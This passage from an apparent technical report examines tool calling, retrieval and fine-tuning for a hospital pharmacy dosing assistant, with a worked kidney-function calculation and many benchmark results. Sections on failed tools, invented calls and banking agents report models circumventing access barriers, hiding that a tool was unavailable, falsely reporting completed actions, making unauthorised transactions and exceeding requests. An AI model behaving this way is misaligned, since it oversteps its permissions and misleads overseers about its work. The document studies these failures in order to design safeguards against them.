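1. The developer puts the name, description and parameters of each tool into the prompt. The calculator's description might be "Creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft–Gault formula, for drug dosing in adults". Its parameters are age, sex, weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL.
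2. The model generates either an answer or a request for a tool.
3. A request names the tool and supplies arguments, such as age 80, sex female, weight 60 and creatinine 1.5.
4. Software outside the model checks the request and runs the code: r = e(arguments).
5. The software adds the result r to the prompt.
6. The model generates another request or the final answer.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) recounts how two early systems helped establish this pattern. Toolformer trained a model to choose when and how to call other programs. ReAct had a model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, so that each result could change the next step.

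The model does not run the tools itself. In step 3 it generates text that the software treats as a request, and in step 6 it generates text about the outcome. Unless the developer adds a check that the two match, a reply can describe a lookup that never took place.

### A kidney-function calculation

Take another patient, a woman of 80 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula is

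clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

with an extra factor of 0.85 for women. For this patient,

(140 − 80) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) = 33.3

33.3 × 0.85 = 28.3 mL per minute

The 500 mg limit for velmoracin therefore applies to her. If the limit at 30 and above is 1,000 mg, anyone who forgot the factor for women would give her twice the permitted dose.

A tested calculator won't forget the factor or slip in the multiplication, and it returns the same result every time for the same inputs. But it can't tell whether the inputs are right, or whether this was the right formula to use. The arithmetic is correct in every row of this table:

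| What the software calculated | Result | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft–Gault with the right inputs | 28.3 | 500 mg |
| The same, with the sex entered as male | 33.3 | 1,000 mg |
| The same, with last month's creatinine of 1.3 | 32.7 | 1,000 mg |
| The same, with her weight in pounds (132) | 62.3 | 1,000 mg |
| eGFR by the 2021 CKD-EPI formula | about 35 | 1,000 mg |

All four mistakes double the dose. A pharmacist would probably question a clearance of 62 in this patient, but the other three wrong results are plausible.

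The choice of body weight can have the same effect. If she weighed 70 kg and was 160 cm tall, her actual weight would give a clearance of 33.1. For heavier patients, many pharmacists use an adjusted weight, which is the ideal weight for the patient's height plus 40% of the excess. Her adjusted weight would be 59.4 kg, which would give a clearance of 28.1 and halve the ceiling.

The cut-off is also more exact than the estimate. At 60 kg, a creatinine of 1.4 instead of 1.5 would put her clearance at 30.4. The assistant should therefore point out any result within a few points of a cut-off.

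### Clinical calculation with and without tools

*MedCalc-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a model can work out the result of a named medical calculator from a patient's notes. Its creators concluded that none of the models they tested, including GPT-4, was reliable enough for clinical use. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected version with 1,100 test questions on 55 calculators.

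Their system divides the work between two models. GPT-5.5 looks up the rules for each calculator, writes a program that applies them, tests it on eight examples and repairs it if necessary. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then reads the patient's notes and fills in the program's inputs. These are the shares of correct final answers:

| How Qwen3-8B was used | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 14.0% |
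| Answering after one worked example | 62.7% |
| Answering after fine-tuning, without a tool | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuned to supply inputs to GPT-5.5's programs | 86.7% |

A single worked example added almost 49 points, so many of the direct answers were presumably wrong because of errors in the rule or the answer format, not the multiplication. The programs added another 17 points to the fine-tuned model's score, but part of that gain comes from the rules GPT-5.5 looked up, not from running code. Zhong and colleagues also cite a score of 85.5% on part of the test set for GLM-4.7, a larger model that had the calculators' rules in its prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% when it could write and run its own code. Ready-made programs may therefore have only a small advantage over a strong model with the right formula.

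The programs themselves were a common source of error. When GPT-5.5 wrote them from parametric knowledge, without looking up the rules or repairing the code, they gave the right result in only 74.5% of cases, even with correct inputs. Looking up the rules and repairing the programs raised this to 94.9%.

Of the final system's 146 wrong answers, 80 involved wrong inputs and 66 came from faulty programs or their handling of units, dates and rounding. One program for converting steroid doses checked whether a drug's name contained "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Unlike a model's arithmetic slips, which vary between attempts, a faulty program's error recurs for every patient with the same kind of input.

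The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that, in an earlier study by Goodell and colleagues, programs written for particular calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents using Meta's LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for agents using GPT models. The programs also outperformed retrieval alone and a general tool for running code. Those models are now old, but the result supports giving the assistant a calculator that the hospital has already tested.

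Testing gets harder as the number of calculators grows. *AgentMD* built a library of more than 2,000 calculators from research abstracts, and a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests. A pharmacy may need only a dozen, so someone could check every branch and cut-off by hand.

### When the model decides whether to call

A calculator helps only if the model uses it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models decide whether to use a web search tool. The models described 500 subjects, including people and products, taken from real chat logs. Each model answered once without the tool, once with a required search and once with a free choice of whether to search. The last column takes the better of the first two answers for each subject.

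| Model | No search | Required search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Mistral never searched when it had the choice, so it gained nothing from the tool. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the subjects but did no better than it did without searching. The hindsight score uses the better of two answers, so chance differences between them make it too high to be a fair target. Even so, Mistral did much better when it was required to search than when it could choose.

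Calculators are a simpler case because they don't return misleading web pages. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted the calculator as necessary for a problem if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for 2,085 problems and didn't use it for 1,559 of them, or 75%. Qwen3-8B didn't use it for 24% of the problems where it needed it, but did use it for 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve alone.

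The researchers could often predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed a tool. In most of the mismatches, this signal was right but the model did not act on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a similar signal to choose whether the model's reply starts with a sentence for or against using a tool. A hospital usually can't do this with a commercial model because it has no access to the activations.

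Models can also call a tool when they should ask a question first. A second paper titled *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), on excessive calling, tested six open models. They were good at making calls when needed but much worse at holding back when a call wasn't needed. In one example, the model made a call although required information was missing. Similarly, if a patient's record has no weight, an AI pharmacy assistant might make a call using a typical value such as 70 kg.

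The hospital can avoid most of these errors by having the application run the record lookup and the calculator before the model answers any question about a drug whose dose depends on kidney function, instead of letting the model decide whether to use them. Some of these calculations will be unnecessary, but running them does almost no harm, and omitting a needed one can double a dose.

Required calls are less suitable for web search, because the results can make an answer worse. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B gave highly accurate answers on 150 subjects without searching, and requiring a search made 32% of those answers worse.

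### Choosing the tool and filling in its inputs

When a model has several calculators available, it has to pick the right one. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, gave models multiple-choice questions about which medical calculator suited a case. On a sample of 100 questions, OpenAI's o1, the best of the nine models, scored 66.0%, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. Current models would probably do better, but the human score suggests the choice isn't always obvious even to people with medical training.

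A dosing assistant does not have to choose between creatinine clearance and eGFR if the developer gives it only one calculator for kidney function. If it needs both for other work, the protocol should specify the formula for each drug, and the application should select the calculator based on the protocol.

The model can also pass a wrong argument to a tool. Zhong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a typed schema, which lists the units allowed for each input and whether it must be a number, a date or one of a few options. The model had to return an empty value when the notes didn't support a required input. Without the schema and three worked examples, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 79.2%.

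The best version of the system filled in 97.5% of individual inputs correctly, which sounds safer than it is. The calculators need about six inputs on average. If errors were independent, the chance that all six were right would be

0.975⁶ ≈ 0.86

so about one calculation in seven would contain a wrong input. The actual share of wrong answers that involved wrong inputs was lower, at about 7%, probably because errors clustered in certain cases and some made no difference to the result.

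Typed inputs catch a missing unit or a word where a number should be. A range check would also catch a creatinine of 132.6 entered as mg/dL, which is really 1.5 mg/dL expressed in micromoles per litre. Neither check would catch last month's value of 1.3 used in place of the current 1.5, because it has the right type and a plausible size.

For this reason, the model should supply only the patient's identifier, and the software should fetch the age, sex, weight and latest creatinine from the record and pass them directly to the calculator. If the creatinine result is older than the hospital allows, the tool should return an error instead of a clearance. The model could still supply the wrong identifier, so the screen should show the patient's name and date of birth beside the result.

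Some inputs exist only as free text, and a schema can't supply the clinical judgement needed to read them. In another of Zhong and colleagues' cases, a heart-risk calculator had an input for whether the patient had high cholesterol. High cholesterol wasn't recorded in the notes, but they listed atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Qwen3-8B entered "false", so the score was 4 instead of 5. A pharmacist should confirm any input that the model inferred, and the application can mark these inputs on the screen.

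### Misread results and failed tools

The calculator may return a clearance of 28.3 and the model may still use the row for 30 and above. Software can easily match the clearance to the correct row, so the tool can do this and return the clearance, the row and the 500 mg ceiling together. The application can then check that the same figures appear in the reply.

Empty results are easy to misread. "No creatinine found" could mean that nobody ordered the test, that the identifier was wrong or that the laboratory system was down. If the tool returned an empty list in all three cases, the model might conclude that nothing was abnormal. The tool should return a different message for each case and never fill in a default value.

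When a tool fails, the assistant should stop and report the failure instead of looking for another way to get an answer. OpenAI tested how models respond to barriers such as "access denied" errors in simulated office work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards used in its products. But in a pharmacy, an assistant that is denied access to the laboratory system could take an old creatinine value from a discharge letter instead.

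An instruction to stop helps only if the model follows it, so the application should also withhold any patient-specific dose unless the record lookup and the calculation both succeeded. The pharmacist would then see which one failed and could look up the value or do the calculation by hand.

### Calls that never happened

An invented tool result is especially dangerous because it looks like a checked fact. Yin and colleagues tested for this with 296 requests that a model could answer only by using a particular tool, such as one for the current time in a named place. The model had no tools in one version of the test and only an irrelevant tool in the other. A judge model counted the replies in which the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

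They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on tasks that required tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before it acted, and another did not. They also tried two remedies on the version that reasoned: an instruction to use only the tools provided, and DPO on examples of honest replies. The last column is the model's score on ordinary tool tasks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Tool-task score |
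|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with the instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The model became better at using tools but much worse at indicating when it had none. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the change to reasoning, but the version that reasoned also learned far more about using tools, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. Their stronger evidence is that training on math problems without tools also increased tool hallucination, probably because rewarding correct answers encourages guessing.

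The instruction barely helped. DPO helped more, but the model still invented tools more often than before the training and lost almost half of its gain on ordinary tasks. Other models started from much lower rates. Qwen3-32B hallucinated in 5.1% of the tests without tools when its reasoning mode was off and 8.8% when it was on.

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, includes a similar test on far stronger models. The model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test checks whether this is disclosed in the final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the disclosure ten times as often as Astra. In a related test on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, including through false reports of completed actions, tool access and checks.

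These ratios are evidence of a large improvement between two models released in the same year, but a hospital can't work out from them how often Astra fails. A tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5%, or 1% against 0.1%. OpenAI also ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour. A hospital that builds its own application would have to write similar instructions and test what the assistant does when its tools are disconnected.

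The most dependable safeguard is a log that the model can't write to. The software that runs each tool records the time, arguments and result, and the application displays this record beside the reply. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* recommends such logs, along with labels for the source of each value. For the 80-year-old patient, the pharmacist would see the creatinine of 1.5, the time of the blood test, the formula and the result of 28.3. If the model claimed a lookup that never happened, the log would have no entry for it, and the application could block the reply.

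### Tasks that need both documents and tools

The pharmacist's question takes a few lookups and one calculation. Other work requires the assistant to find a rule, apply it to a record and change something, with each step depending on the last. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of such work called τ-Banking. The model being tested acts as a customer service agent for a fictional bank, and another language model plays the customer. The bank has 698 documents on its products and procedures. On average, a task depends on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. The agent passes only if the bank's database ends up in the right state.

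The more calls a task needs, the more likely an agent is to make a mistake. If each call had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an agent would complete 9.5 calls without a mistake about 61% of the time. The best result in March 2026 was much lower, at 25.5%, from GPT-5.2.

Better search would have solved only part of the problem. When the researchers put exactly the right documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2's score rose to 32.7%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 39.7%. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to work out which request to handle first. Many agents handled them in the order the customer asked.

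In another task, the system showed a dispute as still under review, and the customer then said the bank had approved it. Many agents credited the money without checking. A pharmacy assistant would make the same mistake if it raised a dose because a doctor wrote that the patient's kidneys had recovered, without looking up the new creatinine.

Scores have since risen. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company behind the test, reports a score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5. The model completed 20.6% of tasks on all four attempts. If every task had had the same 37.4% chance of success, that figure would have been only about 2%. GPT-5.5 therefore handles some tasks dependably and fails others nearly every time. A hospital could run its own tasks repeatedly to find out which are which.

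Sierra also found that GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2, because its searches were more precise. The strongest agents searched again whenever the customer brought up something new. Weaker agents often did more than the customer asked, for example by also filing a fraud dispute when the customer had requested only a replacement card.

On the current version, τ³-Banking, the top three models score between 50% and 52%, led by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted revised tasks and a corrected grader. The earlier grader had marked some successful recoveries from errors as failures.

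Artificial Analysis later replaced τ³-Banking in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 office tasks across simulated business applications. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% with partial credit, but it fully completes only 41.6% of tasks without breaking a rule.

A pharmacy assistant that can only read records avoids the worst of these failures because it has no tool for changing a prescription. If the hospital later adds one, the software should refuse to save any change that a pharmacist hasn't approved. This is stricter than giving the model a written policy on when to ask for approval, which reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% in OpenAI's simulated workplaces.

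## Fine-tuning on a domain, and when retrieval does better

Unlike retrieval and tools, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A vendor may well offer to fine-tune a model on the hospital's own protocols, and a model that had learned the 2026 protocol would not depend on a search that can fail. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the training is for. Teaching a model to answer in the hospital's format is fairly easy, but teaching it the velmoracin ceiling is harder and can damage what it learned earlier.

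### Three aims and the data they need

| Aim | Training examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Format and vocabulary | Questions as pharmacists type them, with answers in the hospital's style | The answers contain facts the model lacks |
| New facts | The documents, usually with many rewrites, or questions and answers that cover them | The model loses older facts, and the new ones go out of date |
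| Use of retrieved passages | A question, several passages of which only some help, and an answer based on those | The wrong passages in training are easier to spot than real ones |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning serves the first aim. To teach a model new facts, a developer can use continued pretraining, which trains the model further on next-word prediction using documents from one field.

Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT) is a well-known method for the third aim. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) describes it as training a model to ignore documents that don't help. A hospital could build an example from the velmoracin question, the 2026 table, the table for velmoradin and a general reference that gives 1,000 mg. The target answer would be 500 mg, citing the 2026 table. Other examples should leave out the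 right table and have the assistant reply that it cannot find a current limit. RAFT also puts some of the documents' content into the weights, and *DKL* (2026) objects that this takes a massive number of generated questions covering the whole collection. A hospital that only wanted the model to read documents better could probably use questions about a sample of the collection.

The pharmacy assistant needs little training in format and vocabulary, because a list of abbreviations in the prompt explains "CrCl" and a template sets the layout. Training on retrieved passages is worth considering if the assistant often takes its figure from the wrong passage. Training on the dose limits themselves is the least suitable option, because the hospital will revise them.

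Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for any of these aims because it uses few computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, which might be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together these contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports a usual saving of two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss in quality.

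### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, designed the experiment that most later work on teaching facts builds on. They first had to find out which facts a model already had. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

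| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of facts that were new to the model. They then tested it on questions about other facts, without giving it any documents, so a lower score meant that the model had become worse at using the knowledge it already had.

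The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set, and the unknown examples had done clear harm. A linear formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

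accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If a training set has equal numbers of known and unknown examples, learning all the known ones adds 3.65 points and learning all the unknown ones subtracts 4.15, a net loss of 0.5. If training stops when the model has learned 90% of the known half and 20% of the unknown half, the formula gives a net gain of about 2.5 points. The effect also appeared on kinds of question absent from the training set, with coefficients of +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones. For example, learning where an obscure place is could make the model slightly worse at saying who founded a company.

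Training only on unknown facts gave 37.5% test accuracy with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. Between those two points, accuracy on test questions that the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training on "maybe known" facts worked best, giving 43.6% accuracy with almost no loss from longer training. These examples presumably taught the model to recall facts it had learned less firmly.

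Early stopping is therefore suited to teaching a model a format but not to teaching it new facts. A hospital that wanted the model to learn its new dose limits would have to keep training past the point where accuracy on older facts starts to fall.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know", in a training set where half the examples were unknown. With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Relabelling reduced right answers from 43% to about 36% of all questions, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" scores zero, the total per 100 questions rises from −14 to about 14. This supports Schulman's argument that examples should match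 what a particular model knows.

The study used one model and short answers, so the size of the damage may not carry over. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, found a large difference between two open models. They fine-tuned both on "maybe known" facts alone and then retested the "highly known" ones. The right answer was no longer the most probable one for 3,192 of 34,426 such facts (9%) in Qwen2-7B, compared with 381 of 34,739 (1%) in Llama 3 8B. Their remedy is a second round of training that adds facts the model half learned during the first, along with a sample of the well-known ones.

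### Learning new facts without losing old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat hallucination after fine-tuning as forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on held-out known facts. Accuracy reached 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

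The researchers then trained some parts of the network and froze the rest. Attention layers carry information between positions in a text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store many facts.

| What training changed | New facts learned | Known facts in the training set | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
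| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All layers, with only known facts in the data | none to learn | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts and taught almost no new ones, so it would not teach the model the velmoracin ceiling. It is useful for teaching format, because even carefully chosen example answers will contain some facts the model lacks.

To add facts and keep the old ones, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation:

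1. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format.
2. They froze a copy of this model as the "teacher".
3. They continued training the original, the "student", on known and unknown facts together, with a second term in the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The task loss falls as the student gives more probability to the correct answer. The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token have moved from the teacher's. Say the teacher gives Italy 90% and Greece 10% as the country of a city in the training set. If the student still gives the same figures, the term is zero. If it has drifted to 60% and 40%, the term is

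0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

apart from a scaling factor. With λ set to 1, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. The student still learned the new facts almost as well as with ordinary training, ending less than 1.5 points behind.

Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse than self-distillation, which left accuracy on held-out facts at 91%. With LoRA, weight decay or penalties on moving away from the original weights, accuracy was between 78% and 84%. The weights LoRA adds change the model's answers even though the original weights stay frozen.

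The researchers repeated the test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers in which facts occur only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. A judge model rated self-distillation's answers slightly above those from standard fine-tuning, and attention-only answers slightly below them. The harm was modest in this realistic case, since standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from its level before any training.

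None of these experiments replaced one fact with another, because the new facts concerned other subjects. But a hospital would want the model to replace its 1,000 mg figure for velmoracin with 500 mg, and a penalty for moving away from the teacher's answers might slow that replacement.

### Why the damage spreads

Fine-tuning a model on new facts might make it less accurate about old ones for several reasons. Training may teach the model to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. The model may run out of capacity to store facts. Or the new facts may interfere with old ones whose subjects have similar internal representations.

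Kaplan and colleagues separated these explanations by teaching the model the countries of invented places. One version used names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of facts, the form of the questions and the training were the same, and the model learned both sets completely. With a million facts, the name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points at every dataset size. If the model had simply run out of capacity, both versions should have caused losses.

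They also made names that were partly identifiers, and measured how close each kind was to real cities inside the model before training. With 10,000 facts, forgetting rose steadily with similarity:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
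| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their theory treats the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan by roughly

learning rate × effect on the answer "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

If enough such changes accumulate, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". The theory predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many the model will lose.

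The result with identifiers does not entirely rule out a learned habit of guessing, because the model could have learned to guess only about things that look like identifiers. But measurements of the model's internal representations favour interference as the explanation. When the model learned about places with name-like labels, its representations of real places shifted by about 11%. They shifted by about 5% when the labels were identifiers or when training used self-distillation, and most of that smaller shift happened in the first pass, while the model was learning the format.

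Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer another explanation. They found that learning new facts reduced the model's attention to the person named in the question, and that holding attention steady reduced the errors. But when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on new people, attention patterns stayed stable while old facts collapsed within the first few hundred steps. They also reproduced the main features of the collapse in a tiny network with no attention layers. In the experiment with frozen layers, accuracy on old facts fell just as far when training left the attention weights unchanged. That result is not decisive, because attention can still shift when its inputs change. But damage to stored facts seems the better-supported explanation.

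Dang and colleagues found the worst damage when every training example of a certain kind, such as every example about university degrees, was new to the model. Even a few such examples did marked harm. Adding known examples at the end of training, amounting to a fifth of the data, repaired most of the damage. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, mixing in old examples helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

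Related drugs often have names with the same ending. If interference works with drugs as it does with cities, teaching a model the limit for velmoracin poses the most risk to its knowledge of similarly named antibiotics, which a pharmacist is likely to ask about next.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval on the same facts

Three studies compared fine-tuning with retrieval using Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that happened after the models' training data ended. They continued pretraining on the relevant Wikipedia articles, either as they stood or with ten paraphrases of each passage. Soudani and colleagues used questions about obscure subjects and fine-tuned on generated questions and answers. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG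 for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, generated over 10,000 questions about events of 2024, intended to require several facts each. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Study | No help | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, original articles | 48.1 | 50.4 | 87.5 | 81.0 |
| Ovadia and colleagues, with paraphrases | 48.1 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
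| Soudani and colleagues, real search | 21.5 | 30.7 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| Soudani and colleagues, ideal search | 21.5 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, trained on articles | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, trained on questions | 27.6 | 81.3 | 65.4 | not tested |

Retrieval added 38 to 39 points, compared with 2 to 4 from training on the articles alone. Adding paraphrases to the training data helped, which fits the idea that a model needs training on many phrasings of a fact to learn it. Fine-tuning made retrieval less effective for all three models that Ovadia and colleagues tested.

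Soudani and colleagues tested twelve models and found that adding fine-tuning to retrieval mostly helped those with up to 3 billion parameters and tended to hurt larger ones. The training method also mattered. With the right passage in the prompt, the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM2 answered 76.1% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with a form of LoRA raised this to 82.1%, but fine-tuning all the weights reduced it to 32.5%. The training questions came without passages, so full fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer from memory and ignore the passage in the prompt.

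Fine-tuning has the clearly higher score in the last row of the table, and the other two models in that study show the same pattern, but the setup favoured fine-tuning. Two different language models wrote the training and test questions from the same passages, so the fine-tuned model had probably practised on many of the facts in the test. It also had a trained component for choosing among four options, while the model with retrieval had only three examples in its prompt. The result suggests that a model can learn facts if someone supplies questions about them. For the hospital, that would mean writing questions for every row of the protocol.

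The closest study to the hospital's problem is about cancer treatment. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, collected 283 findings published from 2025 onwards, each on whether one treatment works better than another, and taught them to five small models in 48 weekly batches. They tried three methods of continued training, three of retrieval, and six of knowledge editing, most of which change or store single facts. The changes below are averages, in percentage points:

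| Test | Continued training | Keyword retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The question as taught | +49 | +11 |
| The same question reworded | +36 | little change |
| The two treatments in reverse order | +19 | little change |
| Open-ended comparisons and recommendations | little change | little change |

Training beat retrieval on the first three tests. Retrieval did badly mostly because the search put the right study among its first three results only about 40% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct evidence, scores rose by 20 to 50 points on every kind of task, including the open-ended ones where training had no effect. Finding a named drug in a dated protocol should be easier than finding one comparison among thousands of trials, but a hospital would need to test its own search to be sure.

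The weak result for reversed comparisons fits earlier research. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on "A is B" does not teach a model that "B is A", and that models generalise much better from facts in the prompt. A model trained on "the maximum for velmoracin in patients with weak kidneys is 500 mg" might therefore fail when a pharmacist asks which antibiotics have a 500 mg limit for these patients.

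The trained models also lost earlier updates as new ones arrived. Continued training raised accuracy on the current batch by up to 50 points, but accuracy on earlier batches was 20 to 30 points lower. Retrieval avoids this problem because adding a document does not alter the others.

### When training on documents can work

The strongest argument for teaching facts through training relies on synthetic rewrites. In a small collection of documents, each fact appears only once or twice, while a well-known fact appears on the web thousands of times in different words. Several methods use a language model to supply the missing variety. EntiGraph lists the people, places and concepts in a document and generates text about how they relate. Active Reading has a model propose ways of studying each document, such as paraphrase or analogy, and then apply them. SEAL trains the model that generates the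 rewrites, rewarding rewrites that help the target model answer more questions correctly.

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler approach, rewriting the source text with seven fixed prompts, does as well or better. The prompts ask for things like key concepts, case studies and a teacher's explanation. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewrites of 200 Wikipedia passages and asked it 974 questions about them without showing it the passages. It answered 58.2% correctly with five rewrites per passage and 70.7% with 27. They then generated up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, or about 120 million tokens from an original of roughly 30,000.

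Thirty thousand tokens is about the length of a forty-page protocol. A hospital could afford to generate 120 million tokens once, but it would have to repeat this after each revision of the protocol, and any error in the rewrites would go into the model along with the facts. The researchers describe their method as a complement to retrieval.

Training of this kind can also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. *DKL* proposes training the base model on the documents instead, then merging its weights with those of the instruction-tuned model. This requires access to both sets of weights, which the makers of the leading commercial models don't provide.

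Small models trained in these ways have sometimes beaten much larger ones. According to the *SPA* paper, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with EntiGraph did better than GPT-4 on questions about its documents. Models of similar size trained with Active Reading did better on a set of questions from Wikipedia than models given the full source text. These results are strong for stable documents, but GPT-4 is an old comparison, and the questions covered exactly the material the small models had been trained on.

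The evidence for models adapted to a whole field is weaker. Two of the five models in the cancer study, MedGemma and Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3, had extra medical training. Thede and colleagues found that these two learned the new findings about as well as the general models they came from and failed on the same kinds of question. This is little evidence of how much medicine the models knew to begin with. In law, Astra for Law's uncertain lead over the general GPT-6.2 Astra on Harvey's benchmark could come from instructions or tools as well as training.

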